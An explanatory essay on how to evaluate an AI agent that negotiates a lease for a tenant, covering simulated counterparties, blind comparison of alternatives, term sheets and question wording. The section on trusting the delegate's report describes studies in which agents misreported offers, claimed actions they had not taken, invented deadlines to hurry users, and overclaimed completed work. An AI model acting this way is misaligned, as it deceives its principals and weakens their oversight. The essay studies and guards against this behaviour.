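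Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, built a test called TERMS-Bench around this idea. An AI agent bargains over a price with a simulated buyer or seller that has a hidden limit, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Fixed rules determine each of the simulated counterparty's moves. A language model then puts the move into words but cannot change it. The counterparty never accepts an offer beyond its limit. For any other offer, the chance of acceptance has roughly this form:

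chance of acceptance = σ(a × margin + b × urgency − c × time left + adjustment for the agent's earlier concessions)

The margin is how far the offer is inside the counterparty's limit, and a, b and c are fixed weights. σ converts the total into a probability. An offer barely inside the limit is therefore more likely to succeed near the deadline than at the start.

Zhang and colleagues gave every agent the same 1,800 negotiations, with the same hidden limits, opening conditions and sequences of random numbers. The 13 language models they tested kept between 19% and 69% of the available gains when a deal was possible. All but the weakest reached agreement in more than 90% of these negotiations, so readers can tell very little about a deal's quality from the fact that it was reached. A simple program that conceded 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer kept 39%, more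 than the weakest model. A program like this could supply an alternative that is known to be weak. It would be a bad sign if a delegate's deal lost to this alternative, but a win would be little evidence that the delegate had negotiated well.

The counterparty's wording affects the deal, as do its prices. All 13 models did worse on average when the messages contained real clues about the counterparty's stance than when they didn't. According to Zhang and colleagues, friendly messages led the models to concede too much, while pressure made their behaviour brittle. If one delegate negotiates with a cheerful landlord and another with a curt one, a comparison of their leases will partly reflect the landlords' tone.

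TERMS-Bench ran each model once on each negotiation, at a temperature of zero, so it can compare models but cannot measure how much one model's results vary between runs. It also covers only price, so an evaluator who copied its design for leases would have to write rules for how a landlord trades rent against lease length, dates and exit clauses.

#### When the simulation is too agreeable

A simulated landlord may accept $1,860 because it is above their minimum of $1,850. A real landlord with the same minimum might refuse because the flat next door rents for more, or because someone else is coming to see it on Saturday. Zhang and colleagues tested 11 of their models again with price data for 831 Amazon products and found nearly the same ranking. This makes the ranking more convincing, but the counterparty followed the same rules in both tests, so the result doesn't show that real sellers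 would accept the same offers. The researchers call for studies with people.

If an evaluator asks a language model to play the landlord, the model may accept leases that a real landlord would turn down. In Qian and colleagues' chip games, the models accepted most offers from each other, while people rejected more of the offers they received.

Telling a model to imitate a particular person may not be enough either. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, had 40 people shop with Amazon's AI assistant, Rufus, and then had a language model imitate each of them in the same tasks. The model was good at matching whether people bought anything, but it chose the same product as the person only about 2% of the time. The experiment studied shoppers, not landlords, and newer models may do better. Still, a simulation could correctly predict that the landlord would sign a lease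 but be wrong about which one. The evaluator can check by showing the real landlord a few of the simulated leases and reporting how many the landlord would refuse.

### Bargaining for deals nobody means to sign

The most realistic way to produce alternatives is for each negotiator to bargain with the real landlord. But this takes up the landlord's time, and it is dishonest if they believe every negotiation could lead to a lease. They might even turn away another applicant while they wait. If they are told the truth, they may be more generous in negotiations they know won't lead to a lease, and the resulting terms might be no more realistic than the lease at $1,500.

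Experiments often solve this by paying people for one round chosen at random. Godazgar and colleagues based each player's bonus on one of the ten rounds, and Qian and colleagues paid people for one of their two games. The players didn't know which one would count, so they had a reason to take each seriously.

The landlord and tenant could make a similar arrangement. Several negotiators would each agree a lease, the tenant would rank the leases, and a draw would decide which one to sign. Everyone would know the rules, and every lease would have a chance of being signed. But the tenant might end up with the lease they liked least, so this suits small purchases better than homes. Letting the tenant pick the lease would avoid that, but it would change how the landlord bargains. A generous lease in one negotiation would undercut the landlord's more profitable leases in the others, so the landlord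 would have a reason to concede less in all of them.

Godazgar and colleagues deceived their participants about the AI players, but they had approval from a university ethics board and told everyone the truth afterwards, and the participants had agreed to take part in a study. A landlord who has only advertised a flat has not agreed to take part in one.

Asking the landlord which leases they would sign is often enough. Mediators do something similar when talks are stuck. As Alexander (2023) explains, the mediator writes out the main terms and gives both sides a deadline to accept or reject them. There is an agreement only if both accept. Neither side can accept just to be polite, because the other may also accept and create a deal.

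The evaluator could give the landlord a list of possible leases on the same understanding, so that the tenant could take up any lease the landlord marked as acceptable. The landlord should answer before the delegate reaches a deal. If asked afterwards, they would compare each lease with the $1,950 they had already secured instead of with an empty flat, and would refuse some that they would have accepted earlier. The landlord's answers would also reveal a lot about their limits, so the evaluator should keep the answers from the delegate until the negotiation is over.

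### How many alternatives to show, and which ones

There appears to be no direct evidence on how many alternatives work best for negotiated deals. Project Deal asked people to rank four bundles, and INSPIRE showed up to five new packages. For a lease, three or four alternatives plus the no-deal option seems reasonable. Each additional alternative gives the tenant more to read and makes the delegate's deal less likely to rank first by chance, which the analysis has to take into account.

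If the evaluator has 20 reachable leases but can show only three, they could pick three at random or choose ones that contrast with the delegate's. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, compared these approaches for a different kind of choice. Their 280 participants watched a simple AI agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected its mistakes. The system then suggested a replacement agent, which was sometimes worse. In most groups, participants saw the old and new agents side by side five times, and chose which to keep each time.

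One group saw the agents on a randomly chosen grid, another on the grid where the agents' scores differed most, and a third on the grid where the participants had made their corrections. A fourth group saw no demonstration and had to accept every replacement. The experimenters scored each participant's final agent across 18 grids. The average was 9.77 for people who had seen the contrasting demonstrations, 9.02 for those who had seen random ones and 8.11 for those who had seen none. The difference between contrasting and random demonstrations was modest (p = 0.037).

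Seeing a contrasting grid helped people most when the replacement was worse. Those who saw one chose correctly in 72.7% of these cases, against 42.0% for those who saw the grid they had corrected. Yet the groups that saw demonstrations were about equally satisfied with them, so asking tenants whether the alternatives helped may be a poor way to find out which way of selecting them works best.

The experimenters could find the most revealing grid because they had a scoring rule, which they had also explained to the participants. An evaluator has no such rule for the tenant's preferences and can only choose leases whose terms look different. A large difference on paper may not matter to the tenant. A start date six weeks later, for example, may be a serious problem or no problem at all. It therefore makes sense to vary the terms that the instructions left open, such as the length of the lease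 and the right to leave early.

Contrasting leases help show what the tenant wants, but they give a misleading win rate. If the evaluator picks only another model's most unusual leases, the result won't show how often the tenant would prefer that model's work. Measuring the win rate requires leases drawn at random from all those the model negotiated. An evaluator who wants to learn the tenant's preferences and also measure the win rate can select a separate set of leases for each purpose and analyse the two sets separately.

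Some of the leases drawn at random may be plainly worse than the delegate's, with a higher rent and no advantage in return. The evaluator has a reason to leave these out, because showing one can shift the tenant's choice among the other leases. But if the evaluator drops one without recording it, the delegate loses credit for a comparison it would have won. The evaluator can instead count it as a win for the delegate without showing it, if the rule they wrote at the start allows this.

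## How to hide which deal is the delegate's and keep its report out

Knowing which lease the delegate agreed, or reading its report on the negotiation, could still sway the tenant, so the evaluator has to keep both out of the comparison. Taking the delegate's name off its lease is easy, but people can often work out a source from other clues. Without the report, the tenant may also miss something they need to know.

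### How knowing the source changes a judgment

In the 1980s, the psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger and their colleagues asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. They presented the same plan each time but varied who had supposedly proposed it. When they attributed it to President Ronald Reagan, 90% of people judged it favourable to the United States or even-handed. The share was 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Ross and Stillinger called this reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because it appears to come from an opponent.

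The delegate is on the tenant's side, so reactive devaluation doesn't predict that the tenant will rate the delegate's lease lower. Reactive devaluation is a bigger risk for leases that the landlord proposed or marked as acceptable, because a tenant who knows that the landlord likes a lease may look for hidden drawbacks. The evaluator should therefore hide which side first suggested each deal, as well as who negotiated it.

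Knowing that a deal is the real one may also affect how people judge it. Students at Stanford University thought more highly of the university's plan to sell its South African assets when it was hypothetical than after the university had announced it. If tenants react the same way, they may undervalue a lease once they know it is the one they would sign. In Project Deal, hiding which run was real guarded against the opposite reaction, overvaluing a deal because it is real.

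Labeling work as human or AI can also shift people's choices. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) showed 556 people pairs of passages written in the same literary style. One passage in each pair came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways, and the language model GPT-4 wrote the other. Participants chose the passage that better matched the style.

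| What participants saw | Share choosing GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|
| No authors, only "A" and "B" | 55.3% |
| Correct authors | 47.8% |
| Authors swapped | 61.5% |

The same passages did 13.7 points better under a human's name than under GPT-4's. The gap between the blind and correctly labelled conditions matters more to an evaluator. Without labels, a small majority preferred GPT-4's passages, and with correct labels that majority disappeared. If the same happened with leases, the label could decide which source had the higher win rate. The effect may be weaker for leases, since a tenant can compare two rents more easily than two literary styles.

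Haverals and Martin also gave the task to 13 language models, whose choices shifted by 34.3 points. So an evaluator who uses a model to stand in for principals has even more reason to hide the source.

Labels don't always have a measurable effect. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 people one of two very short stories, both by Claude, and named the author as a human writer, as Claude, or not at all. On a seven-point scale, the average ratings were 4.72 with the human's name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no name. These differences could easily be due to chance, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Each person saw only one story, so nobody had to choose between a human's work and a machine's, whereas a principal might have to in a blind comparison.

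The label did change how much effort people thought the story had taken. They typically guessed about two and a half hours for the human and six minutes for Claude, and those who imagined more effort enjoyed the story more. People who disliked AI were also less willing to recommend the story under Claude's name than under the human's, while AI enthusiasts showed no such gap. Differences like these can disappear in an average, so an evaluator with only one tenant can't assume that the label won't affect that tenant's judgment.

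A tenant who helped to set up the delegate might lean the other way. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to build AI agents that could express their preferences about household energy. Each person filled in a survey, corrected the agent's description of them, and tried the agent out in an interview. Most came to think their agent represented them well, and some felt it expressed their preferences better than they could. But when Fell gave the people and their agents the same five scenarios separately, their answers matched only some of the time. The agents were also more decisive than the people and more like one another. Fell concludes that helping to build an agent can lead people to trust it too much.

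The study had 12 participants and no comparison group, and none of them judged a negotiated deal, so its result is a reason for caution more than an established effect. Still, a tenant who has spent an hour explaining their tastes to a delegate may judge its lease more generously. Some tenants will favour the delegate's lease and others will mark it down, so the evaluator can't correct the bias afterwards by subtracting a fixed amount.

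### What gives the delegate's deal away

| Clue | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Close match to the instructions | Few of the other leases meet the rent and the date the tenant asked for | Include other deals that meet the instructions equally well |
| Wording | One lease has a "flexible exit option", another a "break clause" | Use one template and one vocabulary |
| Order | The delegate's lease always comes first | Draw the order at random for each principal |
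| A notice already received | The landlord has emailed the $1,950 lease for signature | Hold all notices until the comparison is over |

How well each lease matches the tenant's instructions is the hardest clue to remove. In the original set, Alternative A costs more than $2,000 and Alternative B starts six weeks late. A tenant who remembers the instructions can guess that neither is the delegate's, which leaves only C and the delegate's lease. If every source negotiates under the same instructions, several of the leases will probably meet them. But the evaluator should not drop A and B just because they don't, since the tenant might prefer one of them.

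Changing one term at a time creates a subtler clue. Apart from the rent, the delegate's lease differed by one term from each of the other two, the shorter lease and the lease with an exit clause, while those two differed from each other by two terms. An attentive tenant could work out from this which lease was the original. Adding a lease with both changes removes the pattern.

| | Monthly rent | Length | Early exit |
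|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate's deal | $1,950 | 24 months | None |
| Shorter lease | $1,970 | 18 months | None |
| Exit clause | $1,975 | 24 months | After 12 months |
| Both changes | $1,990 | 18 months | After 12 months |

Each lease now differs from two of the others in one of these terms and from the remaining one in both. The fourth lease is Alternative C, which the landlord was already willing to sign. But the delegate's lease still has the lowest rent, so tenants who expect a delegate to concentrate on price may guess that it is the delegate's.

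Wording can also reveal other sources. A calculation might produce a rent of $1,937.42, which a human negotiator would be unlikely to propose, so the evaluator should round every figure in the same way and check that the landlord would still accept the deal. The evaluator should also check file names, since "lease_final_signed" would reveal which deal is the delegate's. Haverals and Martin avoided such problems by labelling passages only "A" and "B", randomizing their order, and not mentioning AI in the blind version.

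If a notice has already reached the tenant, the evaluator should ask what the tenant has heard and analyse that tenant's choice between the deals separately, as unblinded. Project Deal had this problem because participants could watch two of the four markets on Slack.

A delegate that consults its principal during the negotiation can also reveal which deal is its own. A tenant who has discussed an offer of $1,950 for 24 months will recognise it in the comparison. The delegate can avoid this by asking about priorities without quoting offers, for instance "How much more a month would you pay to be able to leave after a year?" The answer also fills a gap in the delegate's instructions.

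Finally, the person who hands over the leases may reveal the answer through tone or expression. In *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026) studied two fertility trials in which women received either a procedure on the womb or a sham version. The clinicians had to know which they were performing. They gave everyone the same instructions and took equally long over both versions, but the staff's attitude was one of the categories the researchers used to sort women's reasons for guessing which version they had received. This problem is easier to avoid in a lease comparison, because the sheets can be presented by a web page or by someone who doesn't know where each one came from.

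### Checking whether principals could tell

Medical researchers often need to know whether patients could tell a treatment from a placebo. One way is to ask the patients which they think they received and then calculate a blinding index from their guesses. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare three such measures. Bang's index, which dates from 2004, adapts most easily to deals:

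index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ (right guesses + wrong guesses + "don't know" answers)

Suppose 50 principals each compare their delegate's deal with one alternative and then guess which is the delegate's. If 30 are right, 10 are wrong and 10 are unsure, the index is (30 − 10) ÷ 50, or 0.4. It would be 1 if everyone guessed right and −1 if everyone guessed wrong. An index of 0 means that equal numbers guessed right and wrong, as expected when people can't tell which deal is the delegate's.

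Researchers often consider blinding adequate if the index is within 0.2 of zero, or within 0.3 if they are less strict. An index of 0.4 fails both tests. But with only 50 principals, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.62, so the leak could be slight or serious. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues advise researchers to pay more attention to the estimate and its interval than to any cutoff.

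The formula needs adjusting when principals see more than two deals. With four leases, random guesses will be wrong three times as often as right. The index would then be −0.5 with perfect blinding, and a substantial leak could produce a 0, which would look like perfect blinding. A correction used by teachers for multiple-choice tests fixes this by dividing the number of wrong guesses by the number of wrong options before subtracting. If the 50 principals had each seen four leases, the adjusted index would be (30 − 10 ÷ 3) ÷ 50, or about 0.53.

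A blinding index doesn't help with a single tenant, so the evaluator can only ask the tenant which lease they think is the delegate's, how sure they are, and why. If the tenant names the right one because they saw the landlord's email, the comparison wasn't blind.

The tenant should guess which lease is the delegate's after judging the leases and before anyone reveals the answer. If the guess came first, the tenant might spend the comparison looking for the delegate's lease instead of weighing the terms. For the same reason, the evaluator should ask only once. Lensen and colleagues note that repeated questions may encourage participants to try to find out, although 75% of the women who guessed twice in the fertility trials gave the same answer both times. Asking after the tenant has moved in would be too late, because by then they know which lease they live under.

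### When liking and guessing go together

Even a high index does not prove that a clue leaked, because people's guesses depend partly on what they like. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was by a human or an AI, and were then asked to name a favourite. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after allowing for differences between people and between pictures. The link was about as strong for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones.

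Chen and colleagues discuss several explanations. People may enjoy a picture more because they believe a human made it, or may take their enjoyment as evidence that a human did. Some quality of the picture, such as a sense of intention, may lead people both to enjoy it and to think a human made it. Or people may want their answers to agree. They also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them. Each extra point on a seven-point quality scale went with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in the chance of judging the poem human, so the link doesn't depend on people guessing first.

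Something similar could easily happen with leases. A tenant who trusts the delegate may assume that the best lease is the delegate's, and that guess will be right whenever the delegate did well. To check for this, the evaluator can calculate the index separately for principals who preferred the delegate's deal and for those who preferred the alternative. Two invented sets of results, each with 30 right guesses, 10 wrong and 10 unsure, show why separate calculations are useful.

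| | Right | Wrong | Unsure | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guesses follow preferences** | | | | |
| 35 who preferred the delegate's deal | 28 | 2 | 5 | 0.74 |
| 15 who preferred the alternative | 2 | 8 | 5 | −0.40 |
| **Guesses are independent of preferences** | | | | |
| 35 who preferred the delegate's deal | 21 | 7 | 7 | 0.40 |
| 15 who preferred the alternative | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0.40 |

If principals recognise the delegate's deal equally well whether or not they like it, something on the sheets is probably giving it away. If they tend to guess that the deal they prefer is the delegate's, there may be no leak at all, but the index cannot rule out that they recognised the delegate's deal, or thought they did, and preferred it for that reason.

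Medical trials have the same problem. *Do randomized clinical trials with inadequate blinding report enhanced placebo effects*, a review of blinding in published trials, explains that nobody has settled whether a treatment's success makes patients guess correctly or a correct guess makes the treatment seem successful. For that reason, CONSORT, the main reporting guideline for clinical trials, stopped requiring researchers to report whether blinding succeeded. In the fertility trials, all nine women who had the real procedure and knew they were pregnant when they guessed their treatment guessed correctly, though the trials found no evidence that the procedure affected pregnancy.

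Discarding the answers of principals who guessed correctly can badly distort the result. *Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking?* (Gevers-Montoro, Muñoz Laguna and colleagues, 2026) examined a trial in which 98 people with chronic back pain received either real or placebo spinal manipulation. After four weeks, pain on a scale of 0 to 100 was 3 points lower with the real treatment among people who guessed their treatment wrongly, and 26.9 points lower among those who guessed correctly. A likely reason is that patients in the placebo group who were still in pain concluded that they had received the placebo, so selecting people by their guesses also selected them by how they felt.

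In the invented results, 35 of the 50 principals (70%) preferred the delegate's deal. If principals tended to guess that the deal they preferred was the delegate's, and the evaluator dropped the 30 who guessed correctly, only 7 of the remaining 20 (35%) would have preferred the delegate's deal. If guesses were independent of preferences, the share would stay at 70%. The evaluator should therefore keep everyone in the main analysis and report the guesses beside it.

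Asking people why they think a deal is their delegate's can show whether they inferred it from the deal's quality or recognised a clue. In *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression*, a 2026 drug trial, 26 people correctly guessed that they had received the placebo. Twelve of them said that they hadn't improved, and another eight mentioned both a lack of improvement and few or no side effects. A tenant who says "It was the best one, so I assumed it was my delegate's" is likewise guessing from the result, while one who says "I recognised the landlord's phrase about the garden" has found a leak that the evaluator can fix.

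The evaluator can also test the sheets in advance by giving people with no stake in the flat the tenant's instructions and the four leases, and asking them to pick out the delegate's. These people may have favourites too, but they have no delegate to feel loyal to and have received no emails from the landlord. If they pick correctly more often than one time in four, the evaluator can change the sheets before the tenant sees them.

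### How far to trust the delegate's own report

Pan and colleagues' test, PRESENT, covered eight models in seven simulated negotiation games, from splitting $100 to selling a used car. In 14.3% of the runs where an agent had a user to consult, it misled or wrongly pressured that user at least once.

Most of these cases were the misreporting described earlier, such as telling the user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. In 3.3% of runs, the agent claimed to have done something it had not, such as sending a counteroffer. In 2.5%, it invented a reason to hurry. One agent told its user it would finalise the deal unless they objected within two minutes, though the game had no time limit. A language model identified these cases, and its judgments agreed well, though not perfectly, with one researcher's labels for 20 negotiations.

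The misconduct occurred in 8.6% of runs in which the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", so it did not depend on users giving difficult instructions. In one case, the agent promised to make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system".

Pan and colleagues also changed what the user could see and do in runs with four of the models. Under the normal rules, these models misled or pressured the user in 13.4% of runs. The rate was about the same (13.9%) when the user could read everything the two agents had written to each other. It fell to 4.3% when the agent no longer had to ask the user to approve the deal. Agents may be more likely to misreport when seeking approval, or removing that step may simply have given them fewer occasions to report anything. Either way, much of the problem arises when the agent presents a deal for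 approval, which is when a tenant would normally read its report.

Agents doing other kinds of work overstate their results too. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, for example in a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. They compared each agent's final response with the log of what it had read. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Within the two model families the researchers tested most closely, the more capable models were no more candid.

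Researchers had designed those tasks to be demanding. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports that agents had given to software developers in ordinary use. Of these, 37.24% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them, 69.3% exaggerated how well the task had gone.

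A delegate that says it tried every option with the landlord may be exaggerating, much as a coding agent may be when it says it read every file. But the two studies' percentages don't show how often delegates mislead tenants, because neither study involved bargaining and a lease negotiation usually leaves a much shorter record than a software project. The results still show that an evaluator should check a report before accepting it.

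Even an honest report can bias the comparison, because the delegate's lease may be the only one with a report. An account of six rounds of hard bargaining makes the lease sound like an achievement. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, people who imagined more work behind a story enjoyed it more, and a tenant might likewise value a lease for the effort behind it.

### Writing the term sheet

The delegate should not write its own term sheet or supply a summary for someone else to copy. The evaluator, an assistant, or a program can fill in the sheets, using the same form for every lease. Whoever fills them in will often be able to tell from the record who negotiated each lease, so the form should leave little room for judgment. For example, "Early exit: none / after __ months" is safer than a blank space headed "Flexibility".

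The right record is the agreement itself, or the final offer and its acceptance if the two sides haven't drawn up a contract. Earlier messages can be misleading, because the landlord may have offered to repaint in the second round and withdrawn the offer in the fourth. Yang and colleagues faced a similar problem when they checked agents' claims, because a successful test is not evidence about a program that has since changed. They counted later checks as evidence only if the checks were of the same piece of work in the same state. For an alternative that no one has negotiated, the record is the list of terms the landlord marked as acceptable.

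The invented extracts below show how the delegate's report might differ from the term sheet for the same lease.

| In the delegate's report | On the term sheet |
|---|---|
| "I got the rent down from $2,050 to $1,950" | Rent: $1,950 a month |
| "a standard two-year term" | Length: 24 months |
| "available just when you wanted it" | Start: 1 June |
| "the landlord is happy to repaint" | Repainting: not in the lease |
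| Nothing about leaving early | Early exit: none |

The sheet leaves out the bargaining history, the reasons and all praise. It omits the word "standard" because that makes a two-year commitment sound like something nobody would question. It also omits the starting price of $2,050 because that makes $1,950 look like a bargain, whatever the flat is worth.

Everything that binds the tenant belongs on the sheet: the rent, deposit and fees, the dates, each side's duties, the ways to end the lease and the penalties for breaking it. If one lease covers a subject, such as parking, every sheet needs a line for it, even if the entry is "not in the lease". The no-deal option gets a sheet in the same layout. Facts about the flat that are the same under every lease, such as its size, can go on a separate page.

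A second person should then trace every line of each sheet back to a passage in the agreement and read the whole agreement for anything missing from the sheet. Checking only the lines on the sheet would catch a wrong rent but could miss a penalty clause that the writer left out. The landlord can also confirm that each sheet describes a lease they would sign.

If there are many deals, a language model could do the first round of checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's report with the record of its work, guided by the types of false claim they had found in earlier reports. It scored 93.06% on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when they just asked it to find unfaithful claims. A model checking leases would probably also do better with a list of likely errors, such as a figure from an earlier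 offer or a missing condition. It would still need testing on leases, because Yang and colleagues tested their detector on software work.

### Judging blind first, then with the report

One objection to withholding the report is that the tenant may need information in it to choose well. Perhaps the rent could not go any lower because another applicant had already offered $1,950, or the landlord mentioned that building work will start next door in the spring.

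Some of this information can go into the blind comparison without the report. The building work affects what the flat is worth to the tenant under any lease, so the evaluator should verify it and add it to the page of common facts. The other applicant's offer affects which leases were possible. If the claim is true, a lease at $1,900 was never available, and the evaluator should remove that lease from the set. The tenant does not need the explanation to choose among the remaining leases.

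Other parts of the report, such as the reasons for trading a longer lease for a lower rent, are harder to separate from the delegate's point of view. For these, the evaluator can ask the tenant to judge the leases twice. The tenant first judges them blind, and the evaluator records the answer so that the tenant can't change it. The tenant then guesses which lease is the delegate's, reads the report, and judges the leases again.

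Forensic scientists use a similar procedure, linear sequential unmasking, to stop background information from biasing how they interpret evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that a handwriting expert should study the disputed document and form an opinion before seeing the suspect's handwriting. The expert needs both, but seeing the suspect's writing first could influence what they notice in the document. *Biased and Biasing* makes the general point that even relevant and necessary information can cause bias, so the order matters. The delegate's report may be just as necessary to a good decision, but people can read it after they have compared the deals.

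The procedure could follow that of an experiment on how people classify deaths. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants received the autopsy findings and the background to a gunshot death one at a time. They gave an opinion after each and could not change their first. Some received the background first, so the researchers could test whether the order affected the conclusion.

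The difference between the tenant's two answers reflects the effect of the report, but the report also reveals which lease is the delegate's, and people sometimes change their minds when asked the same question twice. If there are enough principals, the evaluator can separate these effects by randomly assigning principals to three groups. In this invented example, each group has 100 principals.

| What the group sees before judging again | Chose the delegate's deal at first | Chose it the second time | Change |
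|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| Which deal is the delegate's | 50 | 57 | +7 |
| Which deal is the delegate's, and its report | 50 | 68 | +18 |

Of the 18 extra choices, 2 come from asking again, 5 from learning the source, and 11 from the report. The evaluator should also count moves in each direction. A net change of 18 could mean 18 people switched to the delegate's deal and none switched away, or 30 switched to it and 12 switched away. In the second case, the report affected many more people than the net change suggests.

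These figures may understate the report's influence. Someone who has already chosen Alternative C may stick with it to avoid looking inconsistent, even though the report would have persuaded them if they had read it first. Adding a fourth group that reads the report before judging would help measure this effect. If the negotiators behind the other deals also wrote reports, the evaluator should show those at the second stage too, so that the delegate isn't the only one to make its case.

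A report can change the tenant's mind by informing them or by misleading them, so the evaluator has to check its claims against the record, just as they check the term sheets. Suppose the tenant chooses C blind, then switches to the delegate's lease after reading that the landlord "would not consider any right to leave early". The landlord would have signed C, which lets the tenant leave after 12 months, so the claim is false and the tenant's first answer is the better guide to what they want. If the delegate had correctly reported that the landlord was willing to renew the delegate's lease at the same rent, the tenant would have learned something useful, and the second answer would deserve more weight.

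## How to show the deals and word the question

With the term sheets ready, the evaluator has to decide what to ask the tenant and how many leases to show at once, and both decisions can change the answer. *The Construction of Preference*, a review of research on why people's preferences reverse, argues that people often form a preference while answering a question instead of reporting one they already had. The tenant might choose one lease from a pair but rate the other higher, without changing their mind about what they need.

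### Five ways to ask

The table shows invented answers from the tenant to five kinds of question about the original leases.

| Question | Tenant's answer | What it shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How good is each option, from 1 to 7?" | C 6, delegate's 5, A 4, no-deal 3, B 2 | Rough strength of preference | Whether a 5 is good enough to sign |
| "Which of these two would you rather have?" | C, not the delegate's | The order of one pair | How much better C is |
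| "Put all five options in order." | C, delegate's, A, no-deal, B | The order of every pair | How far apart they are |
| "Would you accept this lease?" | Yes to C, A and the delegate's; no to B | Which leases the tenant would sign | Which lease is best |
| "At what rent would the delegate's lease be as good as C?" | $1,900 | The difference in dollars | Whether the tenant would sign either |

Ratings let the tenant say that two leases are equally good, but ratings are hard to compare across principals because one person's 5 may be another's 6. Choosing between two leases at a time is easier, but five options make ten pairs, and a tenant who works through them all may contradict themselves, for example by preferring C to the delegate's lease, the delegate's lease to A, and A to C. A ranking orders all ten pairs in one answer, but because it can't contain such contradictions, it can make weak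 preferences look settled.

The question about rent, which researchers call matching, gives the most detail. The tenant's choice of C showed only that its flexibility was worth at least $40 a month to them. Their answer of $1,900 puts the value at $90, because they would be equally happy with the delegate's lease at $1,900 and C at $1,990. Few people have practice at answering this kind of question, so the figure may be little more than a guess.

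Matching can also contradict a choice. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment with two candidates for an engineering job. One scored 86 for technical skill and 76 for human relations, and the other scored 78 and 91. Most people who chose between them took the first. Other people did a matching task, in which they saw the candidates with one score missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their numbers typically implied that they would have preferred the second candidate.

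The usual explanation is that people give the most important attribute more weight when choosing than when matching. For many tenants that attribute is rent, so a choice might favour the delegate's cheaper lease. But people also tend to give money more weight when they have to answer in money, as tenants do in the matching question. These two tendencies oppose each other here, and it is hard to say which would be stronger.

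People's ratings can also differ from their choices. In another experiment that Hsee and colleagues describe, people saw several microwave ovens together. Those who had to choose one favoured cheap models, such as a $139 Goldstar, while those who rated how likely they were to buy each one favoured better brands, such as a $179 Panasonic. An evaluator calculating a win rate should therefore ask every principal the same kind of question. For one tenant, a sensible combination is a ranking of all the leases, a yes or no for each, and a matching question about the top two.

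"Which would you rather live under?" is a better question than "Which is the best deal?", which invites the tenant to judge how well somebody bargained instead of thinking about their own needs. The yes-or-no question should have the same form for every lease, because people can rank options differently when deciding what to accept than when deciding what to reject.

### Why the no-deal option belongs in the set

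Adding a no-deal option to the ranking shows which leases a tenant considers worse than no agreement, because the tenant ranks those leases below it. Suppose two tenants both rank lease C first, then the delegate's lease, then A, then B. One would happily sign any of them, and the other would rather stay put than sign even C. Their rankings are identical until the evaluator adds the no-deal option, which the first tenant puts last and the second puts first.

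The yes-or-no question is still worth asking as a check. If a tenant ranks the delegate's lease above staying put but says they wouldn't accept it, the evaluator can ask whether they are holding out for a better offer or misread a sheet.

The no-deal sheet has to describe accurately what would happen without a deal. The tenant's month-to-month tenancy lets them leave at any time, but it may also let their current landlord end it or raise the rent at short notice. If the sheet mentions only the tenant's freedom to leave, staying put will look safer than it is.

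### Side by side or one at a time

The tenant might judge the leases differently if they saw each one alone instead of all together.

Hsee (1996) tested this in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* by asking students how much they would pay for options shown either together or alone. In one experiment, 112 students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. In another experiment, with 202 students, the options were two CD players, one with less distortion and one that held more discs. The averages below come from the later review by Hsee and colleagues.

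| | Seen together | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Programmers** | | |
| 70 programs, 3.0 average | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| 10 programs, 4.9 average | $31,200 | $32,700 |
| **CD players** | | |
| 0.003% distortion, holds 5 discs | $228 | $212 |
| 0.01% distortion, holds 20 discs | $204 | $256 |
| **The same CD players, with the usual range of distortion given** | | |
| 0.003% distortion, holds 5 discs | $222 | $222 |
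| 0.01% distortion, holds 20 discs | $186 | $177 |

The students knew what a good grade was, but without a comparison they couldn't tell whether ten programs was a lot of experience. So grades decided how much they offered a candidate they saw alone, and experience counted for more when they saw both candidates. A player's distortion was just as hard to judge without a comparison. When Hsee told students that most players had between 0.002% and 0.012% distortion, the reversal disappeared, because even those who saw only one player could tell whether its figure was good.

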